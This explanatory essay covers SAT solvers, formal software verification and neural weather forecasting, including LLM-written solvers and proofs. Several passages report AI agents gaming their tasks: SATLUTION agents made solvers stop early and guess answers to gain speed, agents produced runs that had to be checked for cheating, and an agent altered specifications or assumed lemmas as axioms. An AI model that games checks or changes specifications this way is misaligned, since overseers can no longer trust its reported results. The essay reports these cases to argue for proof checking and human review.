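Suppose an engineer redesigns an adder and wants to know whether it still gives the same results. A program creates a variable for every input and wire in both versions, and clauses for every gate. An AND gate with inputs p and q and output r becomes (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r), (p ∨ ¬r) and (q ∨ ¬r). More clauses require the two versions' outputs to differ. Any satisfying assignment includes an input on which the versions disagree, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, they always agree. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers instead would take about 585 years at a billion pairs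 a second.

Software tools use the same approach to check whether any input could make a program break a rule within a limited number of steps. According to the call for the 2025 SAT Competition, the field's main contest, hardware and software problems that seemed out of reach a decade earlier are now routine.

No known algorithm solves every SAT problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Formulas from real applications are usually much easier than the worst cases. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) notes that modern solvers can handle some formulas with millions of variables and clauses.

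### How a solver learns from a conflict

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). These three clauses are enough to show how it works:

- (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c)
- (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d)
- (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)

The solver first guesses that a is true, which forces nothing. It then guesses that b is true. The first clause now forces c to be true, and the second forces d to be true. But the third clause requires d to be false, so the solver has reached a conflict.

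It then works out which choices caused the conflict. The last two clauses cannot both hold if b and c are true, so together they imply (¬b ∨ ¬c). The first clause forces c to be true if a and b are both true. So a and b cannot both be true, and the solver adds the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b) to the formula. It returns to the point where it had chosen only a, and the new clause immediately makes b false, which satisfies all the clauses whatever the values of c and d.

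The learned clause matters more in a larger formula. Suppose the solver had guessed the values of 20 unrelated variables between guessing a and guessing b. Without learning, it might run into the same conflict for each of the roughly one million combinations of those values. The learned clause prevents this by stopping the solver from setting both a and b to true again.

The solver still has to decide which variable to guess next, which learned clauses to delete and when to restart. People have refined the rules for these decisions over decades. In a 2023 talk, Armin Biere compared 25 competition winners from 1992 to 2023 to support the claim that "SAT solvers are getting faster and faster". The comparison used the same hardware for every solver, so faster chips cannot explain the progress. SAT solving therefore fits Sutton's argument for search, but solvers also improved when people added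 knowledge about how to search.

Biere's group also wrote Kissat, which won all three main-track gold medals in 2024. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, the runners-up descended from earlier versions of Kissat.

### Why a guess about safety has little value

Suppose a neural network could predict with 99% accuracy whether a formula is satisfiable. A company that ran 10,000 checks on a new chip would get about 100 wrong answers and would not know which ones. If the network also proposed a satisfying assignment, a program could quickly check it against the clauses. But the company needs to be sure that no counterexample exists, and a prediction that none exists comes with no assignment to check.

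CDCL solvers can also provide evidence for this answer, usually as a list of the clauses the solver derived, ending with the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so cannot be true. To check (¬a ∨ ¬b) in the example, a checker assumes that a and b are both true and follows the forced values until it reaches the same conflict. It does not need the solver's reasons for choosing those variables, so it can be much simpler than the solver. A small program that has been proved correct with a proof assistant does the final part of the checking.

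According to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), an "unsatisfiable" answer in the main track counts only if a checking program accepts the solver's proof. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula and checking programs had 45,000, although checking generally takes about as long as solving. The proof applies only to the formula, so it cannot reveal a mistake in translating a circuit into clauses.

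### NeuroSAT and learned guidance

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues tried to replace the whole algorithm with a neural network, NeuroSAT. The network repeatedly passes lists of numbers between the variables and the clauses that contain them. Its only training feedback for each formula was one bit indicating whether the formula was satisfiable, yet they could often extract a satisfying assignment from its internal state.

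NeuroSAT trained on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables and could solve some with 200 when it ran for more rounds. It also solved small graph problems unlike its training data, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. However, Selsam and colleagues acknowledged that NeuroSAT was not competitive with the best solvers, and it gave no proof when it predicted that a formula was unsatisfiable.

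*Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a later network that proposes an assignment, measures how badly it violates the clauses and tries again. The network outperformed an earlier neural method on several kinds of problem. The paper suggests that networks could eventually replace handcrafted heuristics, but this approach also searches for assignments rather than proofs.

A network can be more useful as a guide to a classical solver, because bad predictions slow the search but do not make the answer wrong. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) adapted NeuroSAT to predict which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a group of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together. The classical solver MiniSat then gave those variables priority when guessing values.

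Speed was the main difficulty. A solver makes tens of thousands of assignments a second and can have to inspect many clauses for each one. On an industrial problem, one query to the network could take hundreds or even thousands of milliseconds on a GPU. At 20,000 assignments a second, a half-second query takes as long as 10,000 assignments. The researchers therefore queried the network only occasionally. With the network's guidance, MiniSat solved 10% more of the 2018 competition problems within the time limit, but it was an old solver by then, and the strongest solvers might not have gained as much.

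### SATLUTION and the 2025 winners

A language model can improve a SAT solver without slowing it down if it changes the code before the solver runs. Early attempts changed only selected heuristics, partly because whole solvers were too large and complex for the models, as *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) explains.

The chip company NVIDIA went further with SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents edit an entire solver. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one agent planned changes and another wrote the code. Each new version had to pass tests on 115 simple formulas, then on a larger set where separate programs checked its assignments and proofs. Versions that passed were run on all 400 formulas from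 the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes. The agents used the results to plan the next version.

Yu and colleagues then ran the best versions on the 2025 formulas, which they had not used during development:

| Solver | Solved in official competition | Solved in NVIDIA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Best SATLUTION version | did not enter | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, 2025 winner | 327 | 334 |
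| Kissat-public, 2025 runner-up | 321 | 331 |

The second and third best SATLUTION versions solved 345 and 344, so the lead did not depend on a single version. The test used different hardware from the competition, but the top solvers ranked in the same order as in the official results. The result is credible evidence of a modest lead, though the developers ran the test themselves, and SATLUTION is closed-source, which makes independent checking harder.

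Yu and colleagues' claim to have beaten "human-designed winners" is less accurate. Green and colleagues point out that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB used a language model to optimise an existing solver. In the official results, AE-Kissat-MAB's advantage came entirely from satisfiable formulas, where it solved 173 and the runner-up solved 163. It proved only 154 formulas unsatisfiable, while the runner-up proved 158 and the best solver in that category proved 161.

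SATLUTION depended on people for more than its starting code. Yu and colleagues wrote the evaluation programs and a set of initial rules, such as a ban on declaring an answer without a complete search. In an early trial without those rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse. The agents were rewarded for speed, and some of their changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula was satisfiable.

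### The 2026 competition and solvers written from scratch

In 2026, the SAT Competition introduced separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which its *Competition Tracks* excludes from the regular prizes. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group SAtRes, satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track overall, solving 276 formulas. It combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries so that the solver can avoid searching equivalent cases. Its win doesn't show that human-designed solvers are still better than AI-written ones, because the two did not compete for the same prizes.

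Green and colleagues built an AI-written solver from more than a hundred small programs, each written for one kind of formula. They report that it won "the SAT track" in 2026, but they also list satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner, so they probably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas or one of the AI categories.

In a larger experiment, the researchers collected formulas from 189 sources and asked agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to write a solver from scratch for each source. The agents saw 80% of the formulas, and the researchers tested the solvers on the rest. A solver cost $37 on average and took about an hour and a half to produce.

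Specialisation helps because CDCL is bad at some problems that other methods solve easily. Parity constraints can, for example, require every pair among three variables to differ, which is impossible when each variable has only two possible values. Large systems of such constraints can require exponentially long CDCL proofs, but Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations, solves them in polynomial time. On one family of parity problems, the specialised solver scored about 323,000 times better than the best of four competition winners, even including the time to check its proofs.

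The score was the average running time, counting each failure as twice the time limit. Across all 189 families, the typical improvement was a factor of 5 with checking and 12 without. The winners still did better on 68 families.

The agents recognised the original problem behind the clauses and solved it by combining known methods, without inventing new algorithms. For example, one solver detected a chessboard puzzle and showed that the formula required more rooks than the rows could hold. CDCL was still the second most common method, appearing in 57.5% of the solvers.

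Certificates made this approach practical, because nobody had to trust the new code. One solver occasionally lost the minus sign in front of a variable while reading a very long clause, and the checker rejected its answer. The researchers also had to inspect the agents' work for cheating. They found seven invalid runs and repeated them.

### Specialist solvers inside real tools

Green and colleagues also installed specialist solvers in existing engineering tools and tested them on new tasks. The table gives the tools' usual running time divided by their running time with the specialist solver, so values above 1 mean the specialist was faster. It includes only tasks that the tools could finish both with and without the specialist.

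| Use | Tasks compared | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan circuits | 8 of 16 | 3.47 | 2.17 |
| OpenROAD circuits | 32 of 32 | 2.81 | 1.21 |
| C programs, with CBMC | 13 of 15 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Rust programs, with Kani | 3 of 7 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Software packages, against libmamba | 2 of 4 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The specialized solvers sped up circuit checks but slowed down the software verification tools. CBMC and Kani run their usual solvers incrementally, reusing work from one query to the next, which the specialized solvers could not do. Including proof checking in the comparison also puts the specialized solvers at a disadvantage, because the existing tools do not check proofs by default. A large speedup on isolated formulas may therefore not give engineers answers any sooner.

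Agents have also written SMT solvers, which extend SAT solving to constraints about numbers and other data. The solver described in *LLM2SMT* (2026) has no human-written code and solved nearly as many problems as established solvers, though only for one type of constraint. Producing proofs was the hardest part, and it still failed on some problems despite significant human guidance. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports that another agent-written solver beat the 2026 competition winner on one kind of arithmetic problem. Its developers could not rule out that the agent had reproduced existing solvers' code from its training data.

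### Replacing the algorithm or replacing its designers

NeuroSAT was meant to replace the solving algorithm with a neural network that would run every time someone solved a formula. SATLUTION uses neural networks only during development, and its output is ordinary C or C++ code that searches exactly, runs on a normal processor and produces a proof.

Clause learning can therefore remain the standard method while fewer people are needed to improve it. Yu and colleagues write that they had limited knowledge of solver internals, yet their system beat programs by specialists. This is direct evidence that the ability to tune a solver by hand has lost value. It is weaker evidence about expertise in general, because the agents started from five expert-built solvers and had learned from a large published literature. Harrison Green, who led the work on specialist solvers, had also co-written the competition's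 2023 winner.

Some of the remaining work is on the checks that make AI-written solvers usable. For one family of formulas, a specialist solver was 917 times better than the existing solvers before proof checking was counted but almost four times worse afterwards, because its proofs took little computation to produce and a lot to verify. Green and colleagues suggest designing proof formats that let specialist solvers give the checker more help. At the 2026 SAT conference, Ruben Götz and colleagues presented a proof format that many processors can write and check in parallel.

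## Proving software correct

A SAT solver's proof covers one formula with a fixed list of true-or-false variables. Proof assistants also separate finding a proof from checking it, but they handle almost any mathematical statement, including claims about programs that accept inputs of any length. For decades, people wrote most of these proofs by hand. Language models now write many of them, but a small handcrafted program still checks each one.

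### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In a proof assistant, an author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The best-known proof assistants are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean.

Suppose a program should return the larger of two whole numbers, and its code is "if a < b, return b, otherwise return a". Its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, is that for all a and b the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases:

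- If a < b, the program returns b, which is greater than a and equal to b.
- Otherwise it returns a, which is equal to a and at least b, because a < b is false.

The kernel checks each step and that the two cases cover every possibility. If the second case were missing, the kernel would reject the proof. The accepted proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which no amount of testing could do.

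People writing proofs rarely spell out every step. They use tactics, commands that generate the detailed steps, for example by simplifying a formula. A faulty tactic may waste time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic generates. This protects equally well against mistakes by a person and by a neural network, even one that is usually wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to Stanford LCF, an early proof assistant.

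The kernel itself could contain a bug. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers list several independent kernels written in different programming languages. If one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has an error.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, which controls how programs use memory and communicate. Klein, Andronick and colleagues described its verification in *seL4* (2009). It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The first proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it.

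The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and a more detailed one that a computer could execute. They proved in Isabelle that the detailed version did only what the abstract one allowed, and then that the C code did only what the detailed version allowed. The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel.

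Most of the proof effort went into more than 150 invariants, facts that must still be true after any operation. One concerns reply capabilities, which are permissions to answer a waiting program. If such a permission exists, the program it refers to must be waiting.

Verification also found 144 bugs in seL4's C code, in addition to the 16 already uncovered by student projects and an effort to adapt seL4 to another processor. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, but Klein and colleagues report that a lot of them could have crashed the system or made it insecure.

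Changing verified code could take a lot of work. A new command that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Adding reply capabilities affected under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants elsewhere.

CompCert, the other standard example, is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its proof, written in Coq, establishes that the translated program behaves as the original C code requires. The proof took 50,000 lines and four person-years, according to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). According to the CompCert website, in March 2026 the compiler helped critical software for ATR 42/72 aircraft qualify for certification credit, the first time the use of a compiler had earned such credit.

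### Language models on seL4's theorems

The seL4 proof contains more than 20,000 smaller theorems, which researchers use to test automatic provers. The prover gets a theorem's statement and has to write a proof that Isabelle accepts.

| Prover | Test theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 340, chosen for short proofs | 20% or 27% |
| GPT-4o, prompted in a similar way | about 2,800 | 5.6% |
| Sledgehammer, without a language model | the same 2,800 | 40.3% |
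| AutoReal-Prover | 660 from important parts of seL4 | 51.67% |
| Trained model with search and symbolic tools | the same 2,800 | 77.6% |

The test sets differ, so the table does not show steady progress on one task. GPT-4o probably did so much worse than the older GPT-4 because it was tested on harder theorems. The two figures for GPT-4 come from later papers that summarise the same study differently.

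In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AutoReal-Prover from a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They trained it on about 200,000 proof steps, each with a generated explanation of what the step achieves. It writes a whole proof at once, using relevant definitions and previously proved theorems from the project.

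The system in the last row builds proofs one step at a time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a model to suggest the next step from what remains to be proved. For each unfinished proof, the model makes 128 suggestions and Isabelle tries them. If a suggestion cites a lemma that does not exist, another program substitutes real lemmas with similar names. Other tools discard duplicates and look for counterexamples, which would show that an attempt cannot succeed. The search continues from the results the model rates highest. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an older tool that calls automatic provers, tries to finish the most promising attempts.

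Both the training and the symbolic tools helped the system prove more theorems. On a sample of 200 theorems, the general-purpose model DeepSeek v3.2 proved 5.5% by itself and 52.0% with search, retrieval of similar proofs and Sledgehammer. The full system, with its small trained model, proved 70.0%. In a separate test without Sledgehammer, that small model proved nothing before training on seL4's human-written proofs and 59.8% afterwards.

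The model was very unreliable at writing proof steps. On 241 theorems that the system failed to prove, it tried 7.77 million steps, and Isabelle rejected about 70% of them. Most of the rejected steps cited something that did not exist. These mistakes wasted computing time, but none could get into an accepted proof.

The 77.6% also overstates how much of the work the system can do. It mostly proved the easier theorems, whose human proofs account for only 36.2% of the lines. When the human proof was longer than ten lines, the success rate was around 20%. He and colleagues estimate that the system would save 79.8% of proof-writing effort if people supplied the opening lines where necessary. But this estimate counts a one-line proof as much as a hundred-line proof, and it takes the opening lines from finished proofs, which engineers on a new project would not have. People had also already worked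 out which invariants and lemmas the whole proof needed.

### Verified programs and reports from practice

A language model can also write a program along with its proof. Yao gave several models 423 specifications in Lean. GPT-5.4 met 95.0% of them when it was allowed up to 50 calls and could search Lean's mathematical library and correct its errors. This leaves little room for improvement on the benchmark, and Yao calls for harder tests based on modern code.

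Reports from larger projects describe big savings in time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved one stage of the compiler correct. It also mentions a Microsoft team that verified about 50 textbook algorithms. Lean's talk covers Ilya Sergey's work on the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes checking about 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments.

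| Project | Lines of proof | Time with AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiRocq compiler stage | 7,800 | about 4 days | several months for a similar proof |
| Move borrow checker | 39,000 | 27 working days | 5–6 months (estimate) |
| Microsoft's textbook algorithms | over 100,000 | weeks | not given |
| Cryptographic arguments | not given | 1–2 times as long as writing the paper | often 10 times as long |

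These comparisons are rough, and people are more likely to publish successes than failures. Claude also had a good example to follow in the CertiRocq proof, because its author had published a proof of a related stage and told Claude to use the same technique. Even so, the savings are too large and too widely reported to dismiss.

Companies also use verified code in products. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses SampCert, which generates the random noise that hides individuals' data in published statistics. It has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and, for one kind of noise, runs over twice as fast as a common unverified library. Lean's developers do not credit AI with that proof in their talk, so SampCert is better evidence of demand for verification than of automation. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in the language Rust and verifying the code as its engineers write it.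 One developer, Son Ho, claims, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Lean's developers naturally choose examples that favour their software.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026), from the company Runtime Verification, gives a more cautious account. The team translated cryptographic Rust code into Lean and used two AI provers. The provers handled simple arithmetic and case distinctions well, and one, Aleph, proved two theorems the team had left open. People still had to write the specifications, find the loop invariants and choose the mathematical abstractions. The team acknowledges that its evidence is limited and expects this division of work to change.

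### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can confirm that a program meets its specification, but it cannot tell whether the specification is what people wanted. Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be sorted. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Stricter specifications still allow bad programs:

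| Specification | Bad program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is sorted | Always returns an empty list |
| It is also made up of the same values as the input | Drops repeats, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
| Each value also appears as often as in the input | Tries every possible order until one is sorted |

The last program always gives the right answer, but 20 numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. The specification would also have to limit the running time.

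Klein and colleagues accepted the objection that proving code matches its specification shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. But they argued that seL4's abstract specification was easier for people to check, because it was a third as long as the C code and used simpler concepts. The proof also ruled out whole classes of error, such as crashes and infinite loops.

Language models make mistakes in specifications too. Dalal found that Claude sometimes changed the order of "for every" and "there is", which is like changing "for every door there is a key that opens it" to "there is a key that opens every door". Claude also defined attackers that knew less than real ones would, which makes a security theorem easier to prove and less useful. Most of the human work went into checking definitions and statements, and Dalal recommends writing them by hand.

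A model can also change a specification to make its proof easier. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes writing specifications for a small SAT solver and having an agent write the code and proofs. The agent sometimes altered his specifications or assumed a lemma as an axiom instead of proving it. Dalal never caught Claude taking such shortcuts, possibly because the team had told it not to change statements or definitions without explicit instructions. Spiwack suggests keeping the most important statements apart from the proofs, so that a reviewer can easily notice changes to them.

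### The verified zlib and the trusted base

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. In 2026, AI agents wrote a version called lean-zip and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. This theorem alone would be a weak specification, since a program that never compressed anything would satisfy it. But lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format, and it passed zlib's tests.

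*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know about the proofs, then asked it to look for bugs. Claude used fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs to see whether any cause a failure. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

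It did find a serious bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. But it calculates this total with a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the size recorded in a damaged file is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total comes out as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more into them, overwriting neighbouring memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can often exploit. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to cause it.

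The runtime is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a proof's guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For seL4 in 2009, this included the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code. Engineers can shrink the trusted base, for example by compiling with CompCert. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that CompCert preserves the safety properties proved about a program's source code, so users no longer have to trust an ordinary compiler.

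Claude also crashed lean-zip with a file whose stated size was several exabytes. The bug was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. Researchers who tested the CompCert compiler in 2011 similarly found bugs in an unverified part but none in its verified optimisation stages. These results support verification where people have applied it, but a user who knows only that a program is "verified" cannot tell which parts were verified.

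### What a formal proof adds to 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written mostly by an unreleased model, with claimed results on hundreds of open problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

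Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but not all do, and OpenAI acknowledges that the unformalised results could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that several papers were withdrawn or corrected within days, but does not specify whether any of these had a Lean proof.

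If a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician needs to check only that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to follow the entire argument, which is a serious problem with hundreds of papers, some so badly written that even specialists cannot understand them. In the Information Age article, one mathematician said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin.

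OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs of an earlier set of ten results in Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Formalising all of the larger collection would make it much easier to trust, but would not make the arguments clear, show which results matter, or confirm how the model found them. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that a single agent solved these problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

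### Did verification resist deep learning?

Formal verification was never the default way to make software reliable, so deep learning had little to displace. Spiwack writes that programmers treated formal proof as an afterthought for half a century. On most projects, they decided it was not worth the effort and relied on testing instead. Where people did write formal proofs, language models took over much of the work soon after they became good enough. The handcrafted proof-checking kernels are still in use, mainly because replacing them with a neural network would remove the certainty that people wanted from a proof.

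The value of the expertise is harder to judge. One view is that cheaper proofs will increase demand for specialists, because verification would become affordable for many more programs and each would need someone to write and check its specification. New projects are under way, including one to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code. Spiwack, who admits that he sells such services, argues that writing specifications takes expertise beyond programmers' usual skills.

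The opposite view is that agents will learn to write the specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents at GitHub that studied three existing programs, chose what to prove and produced more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. The agents also found real bugs in a drone's flight software, which is stronger evidence than the number of theorems, because an agent can prove any number of trivial ones.

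With AI, the Move project took about a quarter of the estimated time, and Dalal's took between a tenth and a fifth of the usual time. If these reported savings were typical, the number of projects would have to grow roughly four to ten times to keep the same number of specialists busy. Such growth is plausible for a field this small, but nobody yet knows whether it will happen.

Specialists may also become harder to train. The seL4 team made roughly 500 changes to its specifications during the first stage of the proof, and about half of them corrected bugs in the design or algorithms, so writing the proof taught the team a lot about the system. Spiwack ended up with more than 7,000 lines of proof that he did not understand, and when the agent was slow, he could not tell why or help it. People who have never struggled with a proof may find it harder to notice when a specification is wrong.

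## What made expertise last, with weather forecasting as a test

In all seven domains covered so far, networks have taken over some of the work, and handcrafted methods still do the rest. In the table, the first serious challenge is the year a learned system first came close to or beat the handcrafted method on a demanding test. Choosing that year takes some judgement.

| Domain | First serious challenge | Position in late 2026 | What survives |
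|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 2023 | Foundation models lead on average; trees remain standard in credit scoring | Trees where speed or cost matters |
| 3D reconstruction | 2024 | Networks are faster and cope better with difficult photographs; geometry is more precise | Bundle adjustment |
| Camera tracking | 2021 | Hybrid systems are among the strongest | Geometric optimisation, motion sensors |
| Robot control | 2023 | Learned policies win drone races and run some humanoids | Physical models, simple feedback loops |
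| Robot planning | 2024 | A language model beat each single task planner on one benchmark, at far higher cost | Search, especially for shortest plans |
| SAT solving | 2025 | Language models rewrite the solvers' code | Exact search, proof checkers |
| Software verification | 2026 | Language models write many of the proofs | Kernels, human review of specifications |

The challenges all came within about five years. Larger models and cheaper computing probably made networks strong enough for several of these fields at around the same time, so the older methods may have lasted partly for reasons that had little to do with their merits. But some of this clustering comes from how the domains were selected, since the table excludes fields where networks had overtaken the older methods by 2018.

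### Six possible causes

One explanation for why handcrafted methods lasted is that people had an exact model of the problem before they had any data. For example, projecting a point onto a photograph takes one line of algebra, while a network has to infer the relationship from examples. Another explanation is a shortage of training data, which still limits robots that handle objects.

In some domains, users also need a guarantee that an answer is correct, as chip designers do, or at least a quick way to check it. Cost and speed can also rule out a network, as with the fraud detector that had to return a result within 2 milliseconds. Engineers have good reason to keep a method whose faults they already know when a rare failure could bring down an aircraft.

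The sixth explanation is flawed evidence. Early papers on neural networks for tabular data overstated their results, which gave practitioners a reason to distrust later claims. Poor comparisons can also hide real progress.

The seven cases cannot show which of these causes mattered, because there are few of them and they were selected for having handcrafted methods that lasted. The conclusions here are therefore inferences, not findings from a study that compared the fields.

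Weather forecasting is a useful test because it shared several traits with the fields where handcrafted methods lasted. Its physics was well known, its rare failures could kill people, and forecasters had refined their programs for more than half a century. Yet neural networks overtook those programs on most measures of accuracy within about three years.

### How physics-based forecasting works

Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell. A program uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how these values will change over a few minutes, then repeats the step until it reaches the date of the forecast. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and gusts smaller than a cell. Small errors in the starting values grow quickly, so weather services also run an ensemble,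 a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the chance of rain is about 30%. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements in observations, models and computers extended the range of useful forecasts by about a day per decade.

The starting values come from data assimilation, which combines new observations with the previous short forecast. In simplified form, the program chooses the state of the atmosphere x by least squares, much as a camera tracker chooses its path:

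minimise ‖x − x_b‖² / σ_b² + Σₖ ‖yₖ − Hₖ(x)‖² / σₖ²

Here x_b is the state the short forecast predicted, yₖ is an observation, and Hₖ(x) is what the instrument should measure if the state were x. The σ terms are the expected errors. Suppose the forecast for a town is 20 °C with an expected error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 22 °C with an expected error of 2 degrees. The thermometer gets a quarter of the forecast's weight, so the best estimate is 20.4 °C.

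The result is called an analysis. If a weather service applies one such system to decades of old observations, it gets a reanalysis, a consistent global record of past weather. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

### From GraphCast to daily forecasts

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind network trained on reanalysis data to forecast the weather. The network takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which together ran in less than a minute. GraphCast significantly outperformed the best single physics-based forecast, ECMWF's, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range. Its successor GenCast, which produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's ensemble on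 97.2% of 1,320 such combinations.

ECMWF built its own learned system, the AIFS, began using it for daily forecasts in February 2025, and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the AIFS's errors a few days to two weeks ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS. For rain, the improvement is equivalent to between half a day and a full day of extra warning. These are ECMWF's own figures, but ECMWF also built the IFS and had just given it the largest upgrade in over a decade, so it had little reason to understate the IFS's performance.

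ECMWF still runs both its physics-based model, the IFS, and its learned model, the AIFS. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the IFS as "indispensable" for fine detail, because its grid points are 9 kilometres apart, compared with 31 for the AIFS. That argument may not last, because *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026) describes a Google network that already runs operationally and forecasts surface weather every hour on a grid of 0.1 degrees, or about 11 kilometres.

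Fine detail matters most in mountains. Gascón (2026), in *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, compared how both ECMWF models forecast temperatures near the ground. The AIFS completely missed the cold air that collected at one valley station on winter nights. Its three-day forecasts there were 5.3 degrees too warm on average, compared with 0.6 for the IFS. On one mountain top, however, the AIFS was 1.4 degrees too cold, compared with 4.6 for the IFS. In summer, the AIFS gave many more false alarms for extreme heat in mountainous areas than the IFS did.

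### Extremes and broken records

A model with good average scores could still forecast the most damaging weather badly. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons of forecasts for extreme weather. Learned models mostly did better on extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones, while physics-based models tended to do better on intensity, such as the strongest winds in a cyclone.

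Physics-based forecasts also appeared to do better when the weather was more extreme than anything in the training data. The broadest study in the review counted 162,751 heat records on land in 2020, treating each grid point and time separately. ECMWF's main physics-based forecast beat GraphCast and two other neural networks on heat, cold and wind records at nearly every forecast range. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated the size of those that occurred. The researchers attributed these errors to the networks' limited ability to extrapolate.

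Two preprints from October 2026 dispute that explanation: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). They point out that each network in the earlier study produced a single forecast and was trained to minimise squared error, which leads a network to predict the average of the possible outcomes.

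Suppose a town's record is 40 °C, and tomorrow there is a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 37 °C. The average is 38 °C. A network that forecasts this average would never predict a record on such a day, even if it had learned the chances exactly, and its forecast would be 4 degrees too low whenever a record occurred. A single run of a physics-based model would forecast a record on about one such day in five.

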